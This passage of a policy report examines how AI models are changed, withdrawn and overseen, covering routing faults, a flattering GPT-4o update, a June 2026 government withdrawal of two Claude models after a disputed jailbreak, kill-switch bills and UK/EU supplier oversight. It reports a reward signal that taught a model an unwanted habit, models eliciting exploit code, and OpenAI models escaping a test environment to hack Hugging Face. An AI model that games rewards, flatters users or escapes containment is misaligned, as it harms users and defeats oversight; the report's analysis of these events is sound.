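With 1,000 questions per version, the standard error is 1.8 points, more than five times the drop. Each version would have to answer about 125,000 questions for the drop to reach twice the standard error. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 310 questions per version would be enough.

The scores of 80% and 40% are invented. Claude can recover from isolated mistakes, which would make the real effect harder to see. A larger test would have helped only if its questions had passed through the same router as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

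Diagnosis was also delayed because privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read and symptoms differed between models and platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic finished correcting the routing on its own services and Google's cloud on 16 September, six weeks after the fault began, making this an example of the silent degradation that Shelby warns about.

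Customers who reached Claude through another company's cloud were affected much less. They did not experience the corrupted output or the word-selection fault. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A second route to the same model can therefore be a useful backup against faults in how a company runs it, though it would not have protected users from a retrained model that flatters.

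### Change control, step by step

Three months after the CrowdStrike crash, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and Australia's cybersecurity agency published *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide to releasing updates. The guide covers ordinary software, but most of its method also applies to AI.

The operator first needs a fixed baseline, made up of a record of how the current version performs and a copy that it can restore. The record has to consist of scores over many questions, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The record covers only the qualities that someone thought to measure. The copy should include the system prompt, routing rules and chip software as well as the model's weights, since a change to any of them can alter the answers.

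In a staged rollout, a small group receives the change first. The operator then widens the release in steps, pausing at each one to check for problems. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 and could have spared the other 8.4 million. But a crash shows up in minutes, while the flattery took a weekend to become clear and the early misrouting took weeks. The operator therefore has to base the length of each pause on the slowest fault it wants to catch.

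Before a release, the operator should decide which measurements would lead it to stop the rollout or roll it back. CISA recommends written thresholds for acceptable error rates and suggests an automatic way to halt a rollout. For an AI model, the triggers could include complaints, quality scores and the rate of odd characters in its output. OpenAI could also have decided beforehand to pause a release if several expert testers had doubts. Without such a rule, its staff had to weigh the testers' vague unease against favourable numbers when the update was ready for release.

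Users who depend on the system need advance notice of what will change and when, and prompt warnings if something goes wrong. Version pinning lets customers keep using a fixed version until they have tested the next one. OpenAI lets developers request some models by version date. But the rest of the system can still change or fail when a model's version is pinned. Anthropic's customers could request Sonnet 4, receive it, and still get a bad answer because the request had gone to the wrong server.

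A staged rollout would have done most to limit the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update. OpenAI had a warning but no rule requiring it to act on one, and Anthropic had no measurement sensitive enough to trigger a response.

| Step | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, August–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Tests never required a value in the 21st field | No release test for flattery | Tests too noisy to reveal the faults |
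| Staged rollout | None for detection rules | Small trial, then all users within two days | Canary groups did not reveal the faults |
| Rollback | File withdrawn in 78 minutes, but many machines needed manual repair | Testers' doubts did not stop the release; rollback began three days after full release | Complaints not linked to particular changes for weeks |
| Notice | No release notes for rule updates | No advance announcement | Full explanation six weeks after the first fault began |
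| Version pinning | Covered the program but not the rules | Not available for this update in ChatGPT | Could not prevent faults outside the model |

CrowdStrike now releases detection rules in stages, with a waiting period at each, and lets customers choose where and when to install them.

### Similar faults in 2026

The companies' newer postmortems show some progress, mainly in diagnosis. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes three changes that made its programming tools worse. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code reasoned by default to shorten waits, and it reversed this on 7 April after complaints. A change on 26 March was supposed to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier choices. On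 16 April Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, and coding quality fell.

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the reasoning bug. Engineers took over a week to find its cause. They removed the brevity instruction after four days, once a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop, but the whole episode lasted nearly seven weeks. Developers who used Claude directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

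LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers needed warnings during the incident more than an explanation weeks later. That seems right about the bug. It is less fair about the shorter reasoning time, which Anthropic had explained in a message inside the product. The company has since promised to introduce any change that might make Claude less capable gradually and observe it for longer, and to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model. When its engineers gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related code needed for context, it found the bug. The older Opus 4.6 did not, so automated review may catch more of these faults in future.

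OpenAI had a comparable fault that was less serious but had a worrying cause. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was nearly eighty times as likely to appear in a Nerdy response as in any other.

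The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's output as training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Rolling users back to an older version does not remove a faulty version's output from its successor's training data. If the habit had been a tendency to understate drug risks, a hospital might have found the same fault in several versions, including the one it kept as a fallback. During the investigation, OpenAI built new tools for auditing model behaviour, which may help it find the cause of the next fault sooner.

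### The cost of waiting

Slower releases also delay security fixes. Once a vendor publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not installed it. CISA therefore warns customers about the risks of staying a version behind, and urges vendors to make releases more reliable rather than less frequent. AI companies face the same problem if someone discovers a way to make a model leak confidential documents, because a staged rollout leaves some users exposed until the fix reaches them.

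The need for speed can nevertheless lead operators to rush changes that could wait. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, was gradually releasing an urgent change to protect its customers against a newly disclosed flaw in a popular web framework. Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day that its engineers noticed an internal testing tool could not handle the change. They switched the tool off through a different system that reached every server within seconds, although nobody needed it disabled that quickly. This second change triggered an old bug, and sites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for around 25 minutes. CrowdStrike's file was also meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, which could probably have waited a few hours.

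Releasing changes in stages does not have to take long. In 2026 Cloudflare extended gradual release to most configuration changes, with automatic health checks and rollback. One of its systems went through the process more than 50 times in a week. For that system, Cloudflare updates non-paying customers first and moves more slowly with its most critical customers.

Updating critical users last would protect a hospital from a bad AI update, but it would also leave the hospital exposed for longest when the update fixes a security flaw. A provider probably needs two schedules. Routine changes should reach critical users last, while security fixes should reach them quickly, after a brief trial on a small group. OpenAI improvised something similar in April 2025, when it changed the system prompt overnight and then took a day over the full rollback. But even a few words in a prompt can do damage,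 as Anthropic's brevity instruction did, so urgent changes need their own tests and a way to reverse them.

### Taking a model away

Retiring a model is the largest change a company can make to it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users had no transition period, although developers who paid for access through OpenAI's programming interface kept the old models. When users reopened an existing conversation, ChatGPT continued it with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

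Many users objected, some because they preferred GPT-4o for creative work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a popular post from a user who said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to restore GPT-4o. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI could presumably act quickly because it was still running the model for developers.

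OpenAI's next notice gave users only 15 days. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Based on the 700 million weekly users that Willison cites for August 2025, that could still be several hundred thousand people. The percentage also does not show how much these users depended on the model. Organisations on business plans had until 3 April to move the custom assistants they had built on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

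Developers generally get longer notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records 60 days' notice for one programming model in late 2025 and 91 days for a version of GPT-4o. OpenAI gave three to six months for a batch of older models in 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on its developer forum. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models.

Some of that time is lost along the supply chain. Make, which helps businesses automate tasks, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. A clinic that had hired a consultant to build such a workflow might hear even later, or not at all.

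When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it return an error, so the workflow stops and somebody is likely to notice. ChatGPT instead moves custom assistants to a newer model automatically, so they keep running, but on a version their owners may never have tested. An essential service would do better to test the replacement during the notice period and choose its own date to switch.

Keeping every old model available indefinitely would be expensive and could preserve old faults. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of retired models. Anthropic could use the stored weights to bring a model back, but customers whose service had stopped would have to wait for the company to redeploy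 it. The notice periods are designed for retirements that the developer schedules, but a government order can remove a model with much less warning.

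## The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, the company switched both off for every customer worldwide. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days later.

Anthropic had released the pair three days before the letter. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company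 had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

The letter came ten days after the executive order on voluntary early access to top models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls that scheme a de facto licensing system, and the letter made it look more like one.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds as a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person.

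The legal difficulty is whether remote use of a model counts as an "export". A customer abroad who uses Fable 5 sends it a question and receives an answer, but never receives the model's weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under that law (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). House members presumably thought that existing law did not cover it.

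Commerce could answer that access gives the technology away gradually, because a rival can train its own model on a huge number of Claude's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the compiled form of ordinary programs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

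### The disputed jailbreak

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the government's case publicly, saying that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

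Anthropic described something much smaller, saying that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5. All eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders would normally ask.

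Anthropic seems to have the stronger argument about the contents of Amazon's report, though it had an obvious interest in the answer. Officials may also have known of something worse. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that the law did not require them to.

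If rival models could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could switch as easily as anyone else. Good substitutes reduce both the harm and the safety benefit of removing a model. Before ordering a withdrawal, a regulator would need to know how quickly a hospital and an attacker could each replace the model.

### Who could switch

| Customers | Regained access | What they could use meanwhile |
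|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users on Anthropic's own services | 1 July | Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, or a rival's |
| Fable 5 users on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud | Soon after 1 July | The same |
| Approved US organisations using Mythos 5 | From 26 June | Models less able to find and exploit software flaws |
| Other Mythos 5 partners, including those abroad | Later; Anthropic was still arranging it on 30 June | The same weaker models |

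Most Fable 5 users had an obvious substitute in Opus 4.8. They also had only three days to build on the new model, and few companies would have dismantled their previous arrangements so quickly. The withdrawal was therefore a mild test of how much customers depended on AI models. Removing Opus 4.8, which customers had used for longer, would probably have disrupted many more services.

Some companies may have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns about software that automatically adopts the latest model. It also advises companies to check their data restrictions, promises to customers, validation procedures and industry rules before they redirect work to another model. A bank might need weeks to validate Opus 4.8 for credit decisions, even though a programmer could select it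 from a menu that evening.

Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other, so an organisation that used it to search its own systems had to continue with a weaker tool. On 26 June, a letter from Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, including operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom, as Rozenshtein had pointed out, might be best placed to fix the problem.

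In 2025, customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google avoided most of Anthropic's technical faults. Using a second cloud did not protect customers in June 2026, because the order removed Fable 5 from every cloud at once. Access returned first on Anthropic's own services.

Having a second American supplier would have helped customers, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. But on 26 June OpenAI limited its newer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the administration did not clear a broad launch until July. A customer abroad who relies on two American suppliers could therefore lose access to both because of US government action, however different their software is.

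Anthropic did not disclose in either of its statements how many customers switched, which models they chose or how long the move took. It said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", but that figure only measures reach. Customers plainly had alternatives, but that does not show how well those alternatives worked. Anthropic could measure part of this by tracking in its own records where former Fable 5 users sent their requests, but only the customers could count the work they delayed or did badly.

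The British government has ordered an estimate of what losing access to frontier models would cost. The estimate will depend heavily on which models the analysts assume are lost. Losing one new model for three weeks might cost Britain very little. Losing every American model would leave firms with the models they could run on their own computers, some services from other countries and whatever manual procedures they had kept. Duration also matters, because an office that can clear a two-day backlog may not be able to clear a two-month one.

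### The terms of the return

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than were blocked before, so customers got back a slightly different product, and any who had tested it in June needed to test it again.

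Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, rapid notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In its letter of 30 June, Commerce reserved the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Such a broad condition gives customers little idea of what might trigger another withdrawal. Kessler told the House committee that other developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

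### Who may order a stop

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process. It disagreed with the administration about the evidence and the procedure. By the end of the year, two proposals had set out very different procedures.

The first followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order systems shut down if it deemed them capable of "catastrophic harm". TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a narrower power, under which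 orders would follow a catastrophic incident. CyberScoop reports that developers would have to build in ways to throttle, suspend or shut down their models when ordered to by CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

Speed is a good reason to give this power to an agency. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. An agency with staff on call and access to secret intelligence could act while lawyers were still preparing a court application. But the duty to build the controls in advance may be the more valuable part of the bill. In June, Anthropic had no way to carry out a partial ban, so it imposed a total one. If a developer could quickly throttle one function or one group of users, officials could order a less damaging restriction.

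The second proposal was a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The June withdrawal is a strong argument for going to court. A judge could have made Commerce produce its evidence, compared Fable 5 with the models that performed the same task, and heard from customers about the harm of losing it. A court would also offer some protection against political retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the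 June order. Even if Commerce acted only for security reasons, customers had no good way to know that.

The word "imminent" is the draft's main weakness. A model might make serious attacks steadily easier even if the government couldn't show that any particular catastrophe was about to happen. By the time officials could prove it, more services would depend on the model and there would be less time to move them off it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high threshold, and safety advocates called its draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

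The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite problem because it lets an agency act within the hour, even if the agency is mistaken. A control that stops a model everywhere is also a single point of failure. An attacker who stole the right credentials or forged a convincing order could use it to cut off every hospital that uses the model at the same time.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, suggests a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. This seems the most promising approach for models that essential services depend on, especially if more severe restrictions required stricter procedures. For example, an agency might suspend one function for a week on its own authority, but need a judge's approval within two days to keep a whole model offline. The judge could weigh the danger against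 the harm to the services that had lost the model.

### Four restrictions on one hospital service

A hospital might use a foundation model when discharging patients to summarise each patient's stay, draft a letter to the family doctor and book follow-up scans. Researchers might then discover that hidden text in a referral letter can make the model cancel other patients' scans.

The mildest effective response may be to restrict one function. The regulator could order the developer to stop the model from making or cancelling bookings while it continues to write summaries and letters. For that to work, the developer must have built separate controls for the two kinds of work, and the hospital must know which of its systems use the model for each. Clerks also need to know how to book scans themselves. They need a recent copy of the appointments list that the model cannot alter, because somebody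 may already have exploited the flaw.

If the hidden text can also corrupt the summaries, the hospital could fall back to an older model. It should already have tested that model on its own past cases, with its own instructions, and approved it for clinical use. The developer must have kept the older model running, with enough spare capacity for all the customers who would switch to it on the same day. Somebody must also check that the older model does not have the same weakness, because older or smaller models are not necessarily safer. Haiku 4.5, for example, reproduced the exploit from Amazon's report.

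A limit on new users would suit a danger that grows with the number of users, or one that investigators suspect but have not confirmed. The hospital could continue as before, while a neighbouring hospital that planned to start next month would have to wait. This would disrupt existing patients' care less than either of the other restrictions, but it would not stop the corrupted letters already arriving.

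The order would also have to define "new user". If each staff login counted as a user, a newly hired nurse could not use the service. If only contracts counted, a software company could add a thousand clinics under its existing contract. The developer would therefore need a reliable list of the organisations it serves, including those that reach it through other companies. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June, but two weeks later it could supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations.

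These choices need coordination as well as preparation. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes a registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans before a crisis. Each organization would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside, and a public authority would look for gaps. For example, the authority might find that forty hospitals planned to fall back to an older model that could serve only ten. Mengesha expects companies to resist fixed triggers because they limit managers' freedom, and warns that false alarms could create pressure to relax the rules.

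If the hospital stopped using the model entirely, people would have to do the work. Suppose 120 patients leave the hospital each day, and a doctor needs 3 minutes to check a letter drafted by the model but 15 minutes to write one. Without the model, doctors would spend another 24 hours on letters every day, the equivalent of three full shifts. Over 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 withdrawal, that would come to 456 hours. The hospital would need a list of doctors it could call in, forms that work without the model, and regular practice for staff who had stopped writing letters from scratch.

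The hospital could arrange those shifts and finish the letters for patients about to go home if it had two days' notice, but an order that took effect immediately on a Friday evening would leave it short of doctors at the start of the weekend. A regulator could reduce the harm by cutting off the public immediately and giving listed hospitals a short, supervised period to move off the model. But if the model was still cancelling patients' scans, even a short delay could be dangerous, and the clerks would have to take over the bookings that night.

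## How Britain and the EU oversee suppliers that banks cannot do without

For a long time, financial regulators could tell a bank to prepare for suddenly losing a supplier, such as its cloud company, but they had no authority over the supplier itself. Britain and the EU have since given financial authorities direct oversight of some suppliers.

British law calls such a supplier a critical third party. The British regime comes closer to operating governance than any of the frontier AI laws, because it starts from who depends on a supplier and its rules cover changes, incidents and exit. By December 2026 it applied to nine companies, none of them a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

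### How a supplier gets on the British list

Three regulators usually start the process by recommending a supplier to the Treasury, which decides whether to designate it as critical. They are the Bank of England, which oversees the financial system as a whole, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. According to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, the Treasury can also designate a supplier that nobody has recommended, and can remove a designation.

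The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* created this power by adding a chapter to an older law. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that the Treasury may use the power only if it believes that a failure or disruption of a supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Because the test includes confidence, an outage that cost banks little money might still qualify if it made people doubt that they could access their savings.

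Under the amended *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the Treasury considers how material the supplier's services are to "essential activities, services or operations" and the number and type of financial firms it serves. Neither factor depends on how advanced the supplier's technology is, so the amount of computation a developer uses for training, which matters a great deal under the EU's AI Act, would be irrelevant.

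Before designating a supplier, the Treasury must consult it and the three regulators. The Treasury then names a particular legal entity rather than a whole corporate group. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) quotes a letter in which the Treasury told Parliament that it had tried to identify the most relevant entity within each group. The list therefore includes Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL but not Amazon.

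### What a designated supplier must do

Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* summarises the six fundamental rules that apply to a supplier from the day it is designated. The supplier must act with integrity, use due skill and care, be prudent, manage its risks effectively and keep its affairs under responsible control. It must also be open with the regulators and disclose anything about itself that they would reasonably expect to hear.

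The first five rules mainly cover "systemic" services, the ones whose failure could harm the financial system, but the duty of openness covers everything the supplier offers. For example, a cloud company that found a serious flaw in a product no bank used might still have to tell the regulators, who could then ask whether the products banks do use have the same flaw.

More detailed requirements cover governance, cyber security, the supplier's own supply chain, changes to its systems and incident handling. The supplier must report certain incidents to the regulators and keep customers informed during major ones. It must plan how to help customers end a contract, move elsewhere and recover their data. For systemic services, it must also test its resilience and share more information with the firms that rely on it.

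Several of these duties would fill gaps in the frontier laws if they applied to AI developers. Rules on changes would be relevant to updates like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. An exit plan would have to cover the retirement of old models, for which developers now set their own notice periods.

The regulators can demand information from a supplier and inspect it. If it breaks the rules, they can censure it publicly, impose conditions on its services, or forbid it to take on or continue work for financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The last power would be hard to use, because stopping Microsoft from serving British banks would cause the disruption that the regime exists to prevent. Conditions, such as a ban on signing new customers until the supplier has fixed a fault, are a more credible threat.

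The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation differs from the authorisation a bank needs to trade, and that oversight covers only the resilience of services supplied to British financial firms. The regulators do not oversee the supplier's solvency or its other business as they do a bank's. Each bank remains responsible for checking its suppliers, managing the risks and planning for their failure.

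### Three years from the power to the first names

Parliament granted the power in 2023. The regulators published final rules in November 2024, which came into force on 1 January 2025. But the rules bind only suppliers that the Treasury has designated, and it had designated none, so they had no effect for the next 18 months.

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted online services around the world. An automated system had erased the internet address of a database service on which many of Amazon's other services relied. The law firm Morrison Foerster cites the outage, which affected many financial firms, to show how much British finance depends on a few suppliers. It was also a common-cause failure, because products from unrelated software companies failed together when the data centres they shared had a fault.

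The Treasury announced its first four designations on 10 July 2026, covering the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They took effect three days later. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

The November group is a better guide than the July group to whether an AI developer might be designated. It includes BlackRock because it supplies investment management technology to other institutions, and Form3 because it runs payment technology. Form3 is much smaller than Amazon, so the Treasury is evidently willing to give more weight to what customers use a supplier for than to the supplier's size. Form3 also runs its services on several clouds at once, presumably including some that the Treasury had already designated.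 The list can therefore include both a service and the infrastructure beneath it, as it would have to for a foundation model and the cloud that hosts it.

Regulators should soon have better evidence for choosing which suppliers to oversee next. From 18 March 2027, larger financial firms and others covered by new reporting rules must keep registers of their important suppliers and submit them every year. The same rules also require reports of operational incidents. Until then, regulators have to work out which suppliers firms depend on from surveys, supervision and requests to individual companies.

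### The EU's longer list

The EU moved faster, and its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under DORA, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly choose the critical suppliers. They designated 19 on 18 November 2025, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* lists the European arms of IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services among them. Law firms comparing the two regimes in July 2026 still counted 19. No stand-alone AI developer was on that list either.

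| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' recommendation | Three EU financial authorities acting together |
| Suppliers within scope | Any kind of service | Information and communications technology |
| First designations | July 2026 | November 2025 |
| Number designated | Nine by November 2026 | 19 in the first list |

The British law covers more kinds of supplier than the EU's DORA, but the EU has so far named more companies. The Treasury says the law does not limit how many suppliers can be named, but it intends to keep the list small. DORA requires the authorities to consider how easily financial firms could replace a supplier. The British statute does not list this as a separate factor, though the law firm Morrison Foerster expects it to influence future decisions.

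The two regimes overlap heavily for a supplier on both lists. The British and EU authorities have signed a memorandum on sharing information and coordinating their oversight. That coordination could spare an AI developer from reporting the same outage in two incompatible ways, and might let each side learn about faults that first appeared at the other's banks.

### What British firms told the regulators in 2026

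The best evidence on how much British finance depends on outside AI comes from the Bank of England and FCA survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions on AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the firms were using AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warned that different firms had answered each time and that the questions had changed, which limits direct comparison.

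Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported, up from 33% two years earlier. Among systems that firms rated highly material to their business, the suppliers' share rose from 35% to 53%. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, adds that firms gave this rating to only about 7% of all reported systems, down from 16%, although the number of such systems had grown.

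Among responding firms, the number of highly material systems from outside suppliers rose by more than half, since their share grew from 35% to 53% while the total number of highly material systems also increased. Part of this rise may come from the change in which firms responded. The ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, so one or two large banks joining or leaving the survey could noticeably change these figures.

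While 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they built themselves, only 24% reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contract terms. A bank that knows little about a supplier's model would struggle to notice it getting gradually worse, as some of Anthropic's models did in 2025, unless the supplier told the bank.

The survey also suggests that few firms have yet given AI agents the most sensitive jobs. Four-fifths of the 105 firms had deployed agents, but only 2% had any with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one activity the regulators considered sensitive, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. If every agent had stopped on the day of the survey, office work would have slowed, but most payments would probably have gone through.

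Concentration is clearest in cloud and computing, where the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. Models were less concentrated in 2024, when the top three providers had 44% of the equivalent total, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). These percentages count every relationship equally, so a bank's experiment with a chatbot could count as much as its main payment system.

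### Parliament's deadline and the Bank's reply

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, said the Treasury must designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year. The committee said it did not understand why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers. It also asked the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, to make a formal recommendation if progress stalled.

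The Bank replied on 1 April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She agreed that a supplier of AI services could be designated if its failure would threaten financial stability, but she did not commit to recommending one for designation. She wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted the more advanced forms of AI "in a manner that would present systemic risk", though the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly".

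That assessment probably best explains why the list includes no AI developers. The Treasury can add a supplier only if it believes that losing it could threaten the financial system, and a supplier that mostly helps bank employees write code and summarise documents would not meet that test. The largest cloud providers were easier to justify because banks already ran essential services on them. The Treasury also prefers a short list, which makes it less likely to add a company because it might become critical later.

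The Committee got half of what it had asked for. When the cloud companies were named in July, its chair, Meg Hillier, did not press for the rest, but said there "may come a time" when the government needs to consider specific AI firms. The Mills Review, an independent review for the FCA, had just predicted that much of financial services' critical infrastructure would run on AI by 2030.

On the evidence available in April, the Bank's caution seems justified. The Committee has a stronger case on speed, because reliance on AI can build up quickly and the Treasury took about three years to use its designation power after getting it. By November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that advances in frontier AI were deepening links across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". The authorities could start collecting the evidence they would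 need to designate a developer before deciding whether to do so. They could ask the largest banks which essential services rely on each model, and how long those services could run without it.

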